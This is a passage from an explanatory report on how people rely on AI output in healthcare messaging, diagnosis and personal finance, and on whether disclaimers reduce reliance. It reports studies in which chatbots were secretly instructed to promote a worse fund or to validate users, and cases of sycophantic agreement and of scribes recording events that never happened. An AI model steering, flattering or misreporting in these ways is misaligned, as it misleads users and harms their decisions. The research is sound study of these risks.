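| New York (Mandal and colleagues) | October 2023–August 2024 | 75 | 19.4% of drafts shown |
| Netherlands (Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues) | March–June 2024 | 100 | 58% of replies |

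These percentages are not strictly comparable. The Stanford figure weights every clinician equally, whether they answered five messages or 500. By number of drafts, clinicians there used an average of 8.6 of the 59.4 available to them, or about 14%. The Dutch figure covers only clinicians who chose to take an online course to get the drafts.

Clinicians sometimes start from a draft and then replace most of it. In the Dutch study, they began 529 of 919 replies with the draft, but 302 of the final replies had less than a 10% word match with it. Some of these clinicians may have clicked the wrong button. The other 227 replies, about a quarter of all 919, stayed close to the model's wording, and a typical one kept 86% of the draft's words.

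An American pilot by Afshar and colleagues, which Hu and colleagues summarise, found that clinicians used 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing, while overall use was 17.5%. If both percentages refer to all the drafts, clinicians made little or no change to roughly one in seven of the drafts they used.

Physicians sometimes edited the drafts substantially. In another example from Tai-Seale and colleagues, a patient wrote that their knee had got better but their elbow hurt. The AI draft mentioned a possible X-ray or physical therapy. The physician kept the opening sentence about the knee and rewrote the rest, explaining that an X-ray was unlikely to show much without an acute injury and that an examination should come first.

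Such editing takes time, which may be why the pilots saved little or none. Physicians at UC San Diego spent 21.8% longer reading messages once they had drafts, wrote replies that were 17.9% longer, and did not reply significantly faster. In New York, the median response took 331 seconds with a draft and 355 seconds without one, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, but the time staff spent looking at drafts they didn't use often offset the gain. Stanford clinicians spent no less time on messages, though mental workload scores in the survey group fell from 61 to 47 out of 100. That pilot had no comparison group, and fewer than half the clinicians completed both surveys.

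Reviews of the field describe the same pattern. Hu and colleagues found 23 studies of drafted replies. Only seven took place in live record systems, and all seven used GPT-4. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found 35, and reports that in the live pilots adoption was low and editing was almost always needed. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4, so clinicians may now find more of the drafts worth using.

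### Why low use and missed errors can coexist

Biro and colleagues asked physicians to review and edit every draft, whereas clinicians in the pilots could ignore one with a click. The simulation therefore concerns what happens after somebody decides to work from a draft, and the pilots mainly concern how often anybody does. The number of errors that reach patients depends on both:

errors sent = drafts × share used × share of used drafts with an error × share of those errors missed

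Take 1,000 drafts, of which clinicians use 20%. Suppose that 5% of the drafts they use contain a serious error and that they miss two thirds of those errors, as in the simulation. Then

1,000 × 0.20 × 0.05 × 0.67 ≈ 7

so about seven patients receive a reply with a serious error. The 5% is an assumption, and the pilots in the table don't supply a real figure, because they recorded clicks, seconds and wording rather than the medical accuracy of what clinicians sent. The sum does show that low use limits the number of patients at risk without making review any better. If use rose to 40% and nothing else changed, about 13 patients would receive such a reply.

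In the Afshar pilot, use of AI drafts rose from 17.5% to 35.8% at a later follow-up, by which time nurses had joined the project. Better drafts would presumably raise use and lower the error rate, so the number of bad replies could rise or fall. Review might also get worse, since people find it harder to stay alert for rare mistakes.

Clinicians turn down drafts for many reasons unrelated to accuracy, so low use doesn't show that they are catching errors. Physicians in New York preferred shorter drafts, and some at UC San Diego disliked an "overly nice" tone or thought the drafts recommended appointments too readily. The New York system also produced drafts for the 80% of messages that got no reply.

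Choosing among drafts may even make the remaining errors harder to see. Clinicians presumably discard the drafts that are obviously wrong, so the faulty ones they keep are those that look right. The reply about stomach viruses, for example, would not have looked odd to a doctor who had already assumed the child had a stomach bug.

### Errors in the drafts themselves

Several recent studies count errors in AI drafts but don't track what clinicians did about them. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, examined drafts that Stanford's system produced for real messages between October 2024 and January 2025. A physician found at least one error in 57 of 100 drafts. But the researchers had chosen about half of those drafts because an automated checker had flagged them, so 57% is probably too high for the system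 as a whole. In a broader sample of 1,570, two versions of the checker flagged 20% and 22%. Those figures are probably too low, because the checker flagged fewer of the 100 drafts than the physician did.

Most of these errors would not injure anyone. In one of the simulated studies that Hu and colleagues review, GPT-4 drafted replies to 100 invented messages from cancer patients, and about 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death.

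In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) gathered 146,000 pairs of patient portal messages and clinician replies from Dartmouth, dating from January 2020 to September 2024. They trained models on about 144,000 of the pairs and drew their three test sets, of 100 to 300 messages each, from the rest. For each test message, they compared a model's draft with a clinician's reply and estimated how much the clinician would have had to add to the draft and delete from it.

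The best models, Gemini 2.5 Pro with extra instructions and Qwen3-8B, a small open model with special training, would have reduced this editing by only 25% to 26%. When the researchers treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another clinician, it reduced the editing by a similar amount, 24%. Much of the mismatch therefore reflects differences in judgement and style between doctors, and a heavily edited draft was not necessarily wrong.

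More worryingly, the drafts contained fewer questions. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies and about medicines in 30%. Among drafts from three small models with minimal instructions (Llama 3, Aloe and Qwen3), 2% contained questions about symptoms and 5% about medicines. Yet 89% of these drafts contained a medical assessment and 82% a treatment plan, compared with 34% and 19% of the clinicians' replies. A clinician would often have asked Graham what he was taking, while a draft from these models would usually have explained his dizziness and proposed what to do about it. The drafts were closer to recommendations, with less information to support them. When the instructions described the themes of a good reply, the share of drafts with symptom questions rose to 26%.

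Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and was worried about constant nausea. The AI draft attributed the nausea to the drug and suggested that she might need to adjust her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. The model failed to ask the right question, but nobody could have relied on its draft, because Seegmiller and colleagues produced their drafts for research and explain that their hospital network did not allow them to use the models for live messages. Dartmouth attributes the draft to "the portal's AI", which makes it sound as though a doctor had received and corrected it.

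AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the notes from three scribes already in use. Some notes of telephone calls recorded a physical examination that could not have happened. In one consultation, a clinician explicitly retracted a treatment, but two of the scribes recorded it as delivered. The share of notes counted as faulty ranged from 28% to 97% depending on the standard the researchers applied, so an error rate means little without its definition. These figures describe the scribes' drafts, and a clinician who reads a draft before signing it may remove some of the errors.

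### Physicians who received wrong advice

A draft reply is meant for someone else, but when physicians ask a model for help with a diagnosis, its answer can change their own judgement. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of this with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?*, lists the model as ChatGPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced.

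Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult the model's recommendations or ignore them. One group received only error-free recommendations, while the other received three into which the researchers had deliberately put errors and three without. Diagnostic accuracy scores averaged 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

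In the second group, the AI's advice was sound in three of the six cases. If both groups did equally well on those three, the second group's accuracy on the other three must have been lower by about 23 points on the raw scores, or 28 on the adjusted ones. Training and free choice evidently did not fully protect the physicians from flawed advice.

The trial can't show how many physicians gave up a correct diagnosis because of the model's advice, since its comparison group received correct advice instead of working without any. A physician who ignored the model completely would have missed the benefit of correct advice, and might have scored below the comparison group without relying on anything false. Shaw and Nave avoided this problem in their puzzle experiments by including people who worked alone.

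Studies of medical images provide some indirect evidence, though they involved other kinds of AI. *From model failure to system harm* (2026) cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points. Showing the clinicians image-based explanations of the AI's output did not significantly reduce this effect.

Experience partly protects radiologists from following wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers went from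 82.3% to 45.5%, a much smaller but still large drop. The suggestions did not come from a real AI, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice they attribute to a machine.

Physicians also neglect good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites an earlier randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself on the same kind of task. A later trial with GPT-4 found a modest improvement. Physicians in the earlier study would probably have scored higher if they had copied the model.

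### When patients ask a chatbot directly

Members of the public have no clinician to check a model's answers, and less medical knowledge to judge the answers themselves. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked what condition might explain each one and what the patient should do, with options from self-care to calling an ambulance. Some participants were given GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ to help them, all 2024 models that newer ones have since replaced. The rest formed a control group and could use whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

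When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the models did so in at most 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, while people using them did so in at most 44.2%, which was no better than the control group.

The conversations show where the information went missing.

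| Stage | Share that included a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model given the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Model's messages to a participant | 66% to 73%, depending on the model |
| Participant's final answer | at most 34.5% |

Some of the loss happened because participants left things out. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers examined closely, the first message gave only part of the relevant information. A person with no medical training may not know which details matter, as Graham didn't when he failed to mention his tablets. A doctor would normally ask about such details.

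The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two participants described nearly the same symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, but one received advice to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bad advice like this is ordinary model error, but a real patient who followed it and stayed at home would be over-relying on the model.

The biggest loss came when participants left out a relevant condition that the model had mentioned. A model typically suggested about two conditions per conversation, and roughly a third of its suggestions were correct. Participants had something like a brainstorm to pick from, but not enough knowledge to pick well. About 39% of the conditions in their final answers were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked at random.

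Many participants had the right condition on the screen and passed over it, which is underreliance, so the experiment is not simply evidence that people trust chatbots too much. Others may have accepted a wrong suggestion, but the overall scores don't separate the two errors. The participants were also acting out somebody else's illness. With real symptoms, they might have described them more fully and checked the answer with a relative, or been too frightened to weigh it calmly.

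### The bromide case

In *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk describe a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and increasingly paranoid. After he tried to leave, the hospital placed him on an involuntary psychiatric hold.

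Once he had improved, he said he had read about the harmful effects of table salt, which is sodium chloride, and decided to remove chloride from his diet. For three months he had replaced salt with sodium bromide that he bought online. He said he did this after reading on ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride. Bromide builds up in the body and can cause psychosis. His blood bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, and the upper limit of the normal range is 7.3. He spent three weeks in hospital.

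The poisoning is well documented, but the doctors never saw a record of the conversation and could only infer from the dates that the patient had probably used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They don't know what he asked, whether he said he wanted something edible, or whether the answer included a warning. They suspect the passage he read was about another use of bromide, such as cleaning.

When the doctors themselves asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide. The answer also included a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. The man may have received a quite different answer.

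The missing details determine what kind of failure this was. If he asked about chemistry in general and got a correct answer about cleaning products, he used a true statement for a purpose it didn't suit, much as Graham did with his list. If he asked for a salt substitute and the answer was bromide, the answer was dangerously wrong and he relied on it. He may also have read a clear warning and ignored it. Case reports like this one and patients' lawsuits against OpenAI can't show how common these failures are, because nobody counts the people who asked a similar question and didn't act on the answer.

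## What is known about acting on AI output in personal finance?

Financial regulators have spent decades deciding when talk about an investment becomes a recommendation, because a firm that makes one takes on duties that a newspaper doesn't have. Suppose Graham has $3,000 in savings and hears that an electric bus maker is doing well. He asks a chatbot to "list the strongest reasons to buy this share". It gives him five true ones: a full order book, government subsidies, falling battery costs, a new factory and a share price below last year's. The list leaves out the company's heavy debts, because he asked only for reasons to buy.

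### When information becomes a recommendation

In the United States, what counts as a recommendation from a broker depends on whether the message could reasonably be viewed as a "call to action" and would reasonably influence an investor to trade a particular security. The more closely a broker tailors a message to one customer, the more likely it is to be a recommendation. The Securities and Exchange Commission kept this test in 2019 when it adopted Regulation Best Interest, which requires brokers to put a retail customer's interests first when they recommend something.

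Graham's list names one share and gives only reasons to buy it, so it might well influence him to trade. But it doesn't urge him to do anything, and nothing in it is tailored to him. If his broker's app had generated the list and shown it above a "buy" button, a regulator would have a good argument that it was a call to action. The developer of a general chatbot is not a broker, so this test doesn't directly apply to the developer. A separate law covers businesses that are paid to advise on securities, but exempts publishers of impersonal commentary. It is unclear how that exemption applies to a chatbot that writes a new answer for each reader.

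UK law regulates advice on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment. Plain facts are only information, which the industry calls "guidance". The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK regulator, warns in its handbook that information can turn into advice when someone selects it to persuade, and Graham's list is selective by design. Most firms that the FCA has already authorised face a narrower test than companies with no authorisation. They give regulated advice only when they make a "personal recommendation", which is one they present as suitable for the customer or base on the customer's circumstances.

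Targeted support is a newer UK category between guidance and personal advice. An authorised firm groups customers by shared characteristics and offers each group a ready-made suggestion, without fully assessing each person. For example, it might suggest that people with large cash savings consider investing some of that money. Graham's list is not targeted support, because it starts with a particular share rather than a group of people like him.

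Australia's Corporations Act covers any opinion or recommendation that is intended to influence a decision about a financial product, or that could reasonably be regarded that way. Such advice is personal if the provider has considered the customer's objectives, financial situation or needs, or if a reasonable person might expect it to have done so. Otherwise it is general, but giving it still requires a licence. In 2021 Australia's High Court ruled on phone calls in which staff at Westpac, a bank, had encouraged customers to move their pension savings. The callers had said their advice was general, but the court held that it was personal.

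The table applies each test to Graham's list as if a business covered by the rules had produced it. The results are interpretations, not rulings.

| Test | The list alone | The same list after Graham has typed that he is 56 with $3,000 saved |
|---|---|---|
| US: call to action | Arguable | Stronger case |
| UK: advice on the merits | Probably advice | Probably advice |
| UK: personal recommendation | No | Possibly, if the answer seems to take his details into account |
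| Australia: general or personal | Probably general | Probably personal |

The same five lines can therefore change category because of something Graham typed earlier. These tests also depend largely on how a reasonable listener would understand the words, so a business can make a regulated recommendation without meaning to endorse it.

International Adviser's *Young investors placing too much trust in AI, FCA says* reports that the FCA considers general-purpose chatbots unregulated, but that tools set up specifically to give financial advice would probably be regulated. Fatchett (2026), a lawyer, disputes the FCA's view of general-purpose chatbots in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, arguing that it deserves serious scrutiny while accepting that there are real legal complications.

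### Whether people can tell good advisors from bad

*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbot advisors in late 2024 using Llama-3.1 8B, a small model. Each of 60 participants played an invented investor, such as someone who wanted steady dividends. The chatbot interviewed participants about their preferences and then discussed four shares with them, one at a time. Participants then ranked the shares, and the researchers correlated each ranking with a financial expert's, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

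In one half of the study, 29 people tried both an advisor that had the interview notes and one that didn't. Their rankings correlated with the expert's at 0.31 with the notes and 0.11 without. The correlation was 0.48 when the interview had captured most of the investor's preferences, but −0.23 when it had failed to. Participants were almost as willing to use the advisor without the notes as the one with them, rating their willingness at 5.3 and 5.5 on a seven-point scale, which was not a significant difference.

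The other 31 people compared a cheerful, extroverted advisor with a more cautious one. They were more willing to use the extroverted advisor (5.5 against 4.9), but their rankings were worse with it (0.12 against 0.26). With so few people, the difference in ranking quality could be due to chance.

The experiment gives better evidence that people can't judge the advisor than that they followed its bad advice. Takayanagi and colleagues interpret the negative correlation after failed interviews as the chatbot steering people towards the wrong shares, which would be overreliance. But some interviews failed because the participant had confused two types of share, and that participant might have ranked the shares badly with any advisor. There was also no comparison group that ranked the shares without an advisor.

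### What models suggest when asked where to invest

Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann (2025), in *Biased echoes*, asked ChatGPT 3.5, Copilot and Gemini how to invest $10,000. They made 270 requests, varying the investor's age and appetite for risk. The suggested portfolios held over 93% in US shares, compared with 59% in a fund that tracks the world market. More than half the money went into individual companies' shares or actively managed funds. About 95% of the answers carried a disclaimer. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, newer models from 2024, made similarly concentrated suggestions. When the researchers told ChatGPT to avoid common mistakes such as poor diversification, the proportion in US shares fell only to about 80%.

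A risky portfolio like this is not necessarily a mistake. Over the 18 months that Winder and colleagues tracked, the ChatGPT and Gemini portfolios did not perform significantly worse than the world fund after adjusting for volatility, probably because technology shares were rising. No investors took part, so the study measures the quality of the suggestions, not reliance on them.

More recent models seem to give better advice. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) had about 1,000 American adults write requests for help with spending and investing. They put these to GPT-5.2 and simulated the lives of people who followed its answers every year. Nearly all the simulated people had more than $10,000 saved by age 30, and they held mostly broad funds instead of single shares or cryptocurrency. Following the advice would bring most respondents closer to what standard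 economic theory recommends. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar results. The advice still had faults, such as telling people who had lost their jobs to cut spending sharply even when they had enough savings to avoid it.

Better models may explain only part of the contrast. Winder and colleagues asked for a table with ticker symbols, the codes that identify traded shares and funds, which may have prompted specific stock picks. The people in the later study mostly described their lives and asked what to do. Graham's request was narrower than either, since he had already chosen the share and wanted reasons to buy it. A model that would recommend a broad fund in response to an open question may still give him five good reasons to buy shares in a bus company if he asks for them.

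In 2025 the British consumer group Which? asked several AI tools how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance in an ISA, a tax-free savings account. The real limit was £20,000, but ChatGPT and Copilot answered without correcting the figure. This error would become overreliance if a saver acted on the answer and paid in the extra £5,000.

People may lose more to fraud by ignoring a model than by listening to it. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026) compared seven models with 1,201 people across twelve investment scenarios, some fraudulent. The models were better than the people at spotting fraud and at resisting pressure from an investor who wanted to believe in the scheme.

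### What people do with the advice

*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a spring 2024 experiment on whether people act on AI suggestions. In it, 400 South Korean employees divided a hypothetical pension among eleven products, with a small bonus that depended on the simulated result. They then saw one of two AI portfolios and could revise their choice. GPT-4 Turbo's portfolio was risky, with 30% in one very-high-risk product, while GPT-4o's was cautious, with 5% in that product.

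About 81% of participants revised their portfolio. Of those, 95% moved towards the advice, and they went about halfway. Overall, 37% of the difference between the two AI portfolios carried through to people's final choices. The two portfolios differed by 25 percentage points in the very-high-risk product, so the effect there would be about nine percentage points of a person's pension. Adding a short explanation had no detectable effect.

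This is clearly reliance but not overreliance, because neither portfolio was wrong. People who saw the risky portfolio took more risk for more expected return, with no detectable difference in return per unit of risk. Some participants also undervalued the advice. About 27% believed their original portfolio beat the AI's on both risk and return, but this was true for only 3%.

The advice was also arbitrary, which is more troubling. Choi and colleagues sent each model the same request 100 times and used its most common answer. GPT-4 Turbo gave its most common portfolio 32 times, and GPT-4o only 16 times. A user who asked once would probably have received a different portfolio and would not have known that there were others.

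The clearest evidence of overreliance comes from an experiment with a definite right answer. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, had participants decide how much of 100 units of income to invest in each of six periods, and then choose between two funds that tracked the same index. Fund A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value. Fund B charged 6 units per purchase and 3% of the final value. Since both funds grow at the same rate, the better one is whichever leaves more after fees:

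A: (amount − 2) × 0.91
B: (amount − 6) × 0.97

Before growth, someone investing 40 units keeps 34.58 with fund A and 32.98 with fund B, while someone investing 100 keeps 89.18 with A and 91.18 with B. The two funds are equal at about 66.7 units. A is better below that amount and B is better above it, whatever the market does.

The chatbot ran on GPT-5 mini, and the researchers secretly instructed it to promote one randomly chosen fund. Without advice, 63.7% of participants chose the better fund.

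| Advisor | Chose the better fund when the advisor promoted it | Chose the better fund when the advisor promoted the other one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, neutral presentation | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Another participant | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Self-reported financial professional | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Bad advice from the neutral chatbot lowered the share of good choices by 29.3 percentage points. If the advice led nobody to the better fund by accident, it dissuaded about 46% of the people who would otherwise have chosen that fund (29.3 ÷ 63.7). Among people who had invested at least 67 units, 87.7% chose correctly without advice, compared with 48.4% of those who got bad advice from the neutral chatbot. Telling participants that the bank had a financial interest in their choice made no significant difference.

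Two features of the experiment's design limit how far its results apply to ordinary chatbots. GPT-5 mini identified the better fund 99% of the time when asked neutrally, so its bad advice came from its instructions rather than mistakes. The experiment is therefore most relevant to chatbots run by a bank or seller with something to gain. Participants also had little reason to argue with the advisor or do the sum themselves, because under the experiment's payment formula, choosing the worse fund cost them less than ten pence on average.

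Trusting a chatbot doesn't always change what people do. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment with 572 people, some of whom advised others. The decision-makers chose how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest got no advice. They rated the chatbot as much more trustworthy than the human advisors. But average donations didn't differ significantly between the groups: £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice.

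The chatbot may have had little effect because it rarely pushed people to change their plans. It affirmed what the person was planning in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisors, and the amounts it suggested averaged £36.70, close to the human advisors' £35.90. When the researchers asked the model directly, without a conversation, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. People also know how generous they want to be, whereas few can compare two kinds of fund fee in their heads. The experiment shows that people can trust an advisor highly without measurably relying on it, at least when there is no right answer and the advisor mostly agrees with them.

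*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which customers of a European savings bank were more likely to follow advice from a human working with AI than from AI alone. The AI was a system built for the task, not a general chatbot.

### Talking an idea over

*Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (Ross, So and Lo, 2026) comes closest to testing Graham's situation, in which someone wants to explore an idea he already likes. Its participants held common misconceptions about money. Some discussed their misconception with a chatbot that had no instruction to correct it, some wrote down their own reasons for believing it, and some did an unrelated task. The researchers counted a belief as entrenched if it strengthened by at least five points on a scale from −100 to 100.

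Beliefs became entrenched in 10.8% of people who did the unrelated task, about 20% of those who wrote down their reasons and 27.6% of those who talked to the chatbot. The average belief in the chatbot group did not change significantly, so the effect was limited to a minority. When the researchers told the chatbot to argue against the misconception, belief in it dropped by about 49 points more than after the unrelated task.

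One likely reason is that the model was inconsistent. When Ross and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate the misconceptions several times, it agreed on average with some of them. Someone who discusses a bad idea with the model may therefore find that it agrees, or at least doesn't object, and conclude that the idea is reasonable. The study measured beliefs, not purchases, so it shows how overreliance could begin but not that anyone lost money.

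### How many people use chatbots for money decisions

International Adviser reports that in FCA research on 18- to 40-year-olds who invest or are considering it, two thirds regularly used AI for help with investing. Some 38% were happy to make an investment decision based only on AI output. About 44% wrongly believed that regulation covers AI-generated financial information, and 32% thought an official scheme could compensate them if the advice turned out badly. However, 73% knew that AI can be inaccurate, and 86% saw the need to check its sources. These answers show that people use AI and are willing to rely on it, but not how often they acted on incorrect output.

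Usage records don't depend on self-report. Ecker, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.7 million stock-related questions that users put to a large Chinese AI platform in the first half of 2024 and found that activity rose around company announcements.

ChatGPT outages give stronger evidence that these answers affect trading. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a study by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, which found that trading volume dropped markedly when ChatGPT went down unexpectedly, especially in companies with recent news. Some investors were evidently waiting for the chatbot before they traded. But AI-assisted trading also made prices more informative in the long run, so much of this large-scale reliance may have been appropriate.

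The FCA has responded with warnings more than rules. The Mills Review, which it commissioned and published in July 2026, found that 11 million UK adults were open to AI that makes financial decisions within preset limits, according to *Advice Without an Adviser* (Brinsa, 2026). The review recommended assessing within three to six months whether general-purpose models should come under the FCA's rules, according to CFi.CN's *英国拟监管ChatGPT等AI金融工具 投资者需警惕* (2026), but it did not call for AI-specific regulation. In October the FCA urged AI providers to make the limits of chatbots' financial guidance clearer, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). That month its head of consumer investments told the trade press that the FCA would not push for new legislation, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for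 legislative change on AI* (2026).

### Why documented losses are rare

Chatbots are widely used for financial advice, but well-documented cases of people losing money by following them are harder to find than cases of medical injury. Finance has no obvious equivalent of the man who poisoned himself with bromide after consulting a chatbot. This could mean that the harm is smaller, since many people take only part of the advice, and a recent model's general suggestions may be better than what they would have done alone.

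But financial harm is also much harder to see. The man's doctors could measure the bromide in his blood, while a bad portfolio usually just grows more slowly than a good one. Suppose a chatbot's portfolio earns one percentage point a year less than a world fund on average, and that the yearly gap between them varies independently with a standard deviation of 10 points. After n years, the uncertainty in the average gap (its standard error) is 10 ÷ √n points. For the one-point shortfall to be twice that uncertainty,

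n = (2 × 10 ÷ 1)² = 400 years

so no investor could detect it from their own returns. Over a 30-year career, though, it would leave a single sum invested at the start about a quarter smaller.

Luck can also hide poor advice in the short run. If Graham's shares in the bus company rise by 20% because the whole market does, he will probably conclude that the five reasons were good ones. If the shares later fall, he can blame interest rates, the company's managers or his own timing. Users may even cause a rise themselves. A professor quoted by CUHK Business School explains that AI tools echo existing market sentiment, and that people who trust the answers and buy could together push the price up.

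Losses that people do notice may still leave no record. A client who loses money on a regulated adviser's recommendation can complain to an ombudsman, and researchers and regulators can count those complaints. A user of a general-purpose chatbot has none of the protections that come with regulated advice (PYMNTS, *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice*, 2026), so there is usually no complaint to count.

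## Do disclaimers and hedges make people rely less on wrong output?

Developers and deployers warn people about AI output mostly with disclaimers, which are general warnings attached to every output, such as "this is not financial advice". A hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but the factory may not have opened yet", marks one claim as uncertain. A disclaimer under Graham's five reasons to buy shares in the bus maker would have applied to all five, while a hedge could have shown him which one to check first.

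Experiments suggest that disclaimers lower people's opinion of a chatbot more than they change what people do. Hedges change behaviour more than disclaimers do, but whether that helps depends on which answers are hedged and what people do once they have doubts.

### Scepticism, checking and reliance

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on false but plausible AI answers, distinguishes scepticism, verification and reliance as three points at which a warning can work. Scepticism is recognising that an answer may be wrong or may need checking. Verification is comparing the answer with another source, which a person can attempt without finding the error.

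Doubting AI output, checking it and relying on it less don't always go together. Graham could doubt his list of causes and still cancel the doctor's appointment, because looking into it seems like a nuisance. He could look up whether dehydration causes dizziness, find that it does, and feel more confident in the wrong conclusion. Or he could ignore the list without checking it, because he dislikes chatbots.

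All 18 studies in the review's main table measure reliance, but only six measure checking and only two measure scepticism. When a warning fails in a study that doesn't measure all three, it is often unclear whether people missed the warning, noticed it but didn't check the output, or checked and found nothing wrong. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings are among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt but have the weakest and most mixed effects.

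### What general warnings change

The warning under ChatGPT's text box made no measurable difference in an experiment by Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*. They asked 186 fourth-year medical students to diagnose three written cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one diagnosis, students saw feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, in favor of the other. A randomly chosen group also saw a prominent copy of the warning. Students switched diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

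The title overstates this result. Few students in either group took the advice, so a warning had little reliance to reduce. The estimate is also imprecise: the data are compatible with the warning halving the odds of a switch or more than doubling them. Kıyak and colleagues wrote each case to fit both diagnoses, so a student who switched had not clearly made a mistake, and the study therefore did not measure overreliance.

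A larger experiment tested warnings about sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter people and agree with them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a version of GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the model treat the person's behaviour as reasonable. Some participants saw a banner above the chat that identified the chatbot as AI, which had no detectable effect. Others saw a banner warning that the chatbot might validate them "even when you are wrong", and a third version of the banner added that this could harm their relationships and well-being.

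The two stronger banners lowered participants' trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and in its competence by 0.11. But participants did not become significantly less convinced that they had been right, or more willing to apologise and make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues interpret this as a gap between how people see the chatbot and how much it influences them.

The stronger banners may have affected people's belief that they had been right almost as much as their trust in the chatbot's competence. They reduced that belief by 0.08 to 0.09 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant but was almost as large as the significant drop in trust. The evidence that the banners had little effect is stronger for willingness to make amends, which hardly changed. No group talked to a neutral chatbot, so the experiment can't show how much the chatbot had influenced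 people in the first place.

A warning may lower people's trust in AI without making them more accurate. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that people who trusted a chatbot more did worse on questions it answered incorrectly, but this is a correlation. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Spearing and colleagues in which discrediting AI as a source lowered general trust in it without reducing the influence of specific false statements.

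Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, found that the placement of a disclaimer made no significant difference to how much people trusted texts on finance, medicine and AI. But the study had only 52 participants, who rated their trust and made no decisions. The ratings may not mean much, because participants said the disclaimer influenced them nearly as much when the text had none (3.12 out of 5) as when it had one (3.23 to 3.40).

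Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) report the best result for a disclaimer in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* They recruited 400 people to answer two logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. Participants first answered alone. They then saw either good or bad advice from GPT-4o, chosen at random, and answered again.

One group saw the advice as the model wrote it. A second saw it with a reminder at the end to verify the information and adapt it to their own problem. A third saw it with red and pink highlighting on the words where the model's uncertainty was highest. The fourth saw only the reasoning and had to work out the final answer themselves. The table covers only the logic questions, in cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer.

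| How the advice appeared | Followed it when it was right | Rejected it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66% | 44% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 56% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 63% |

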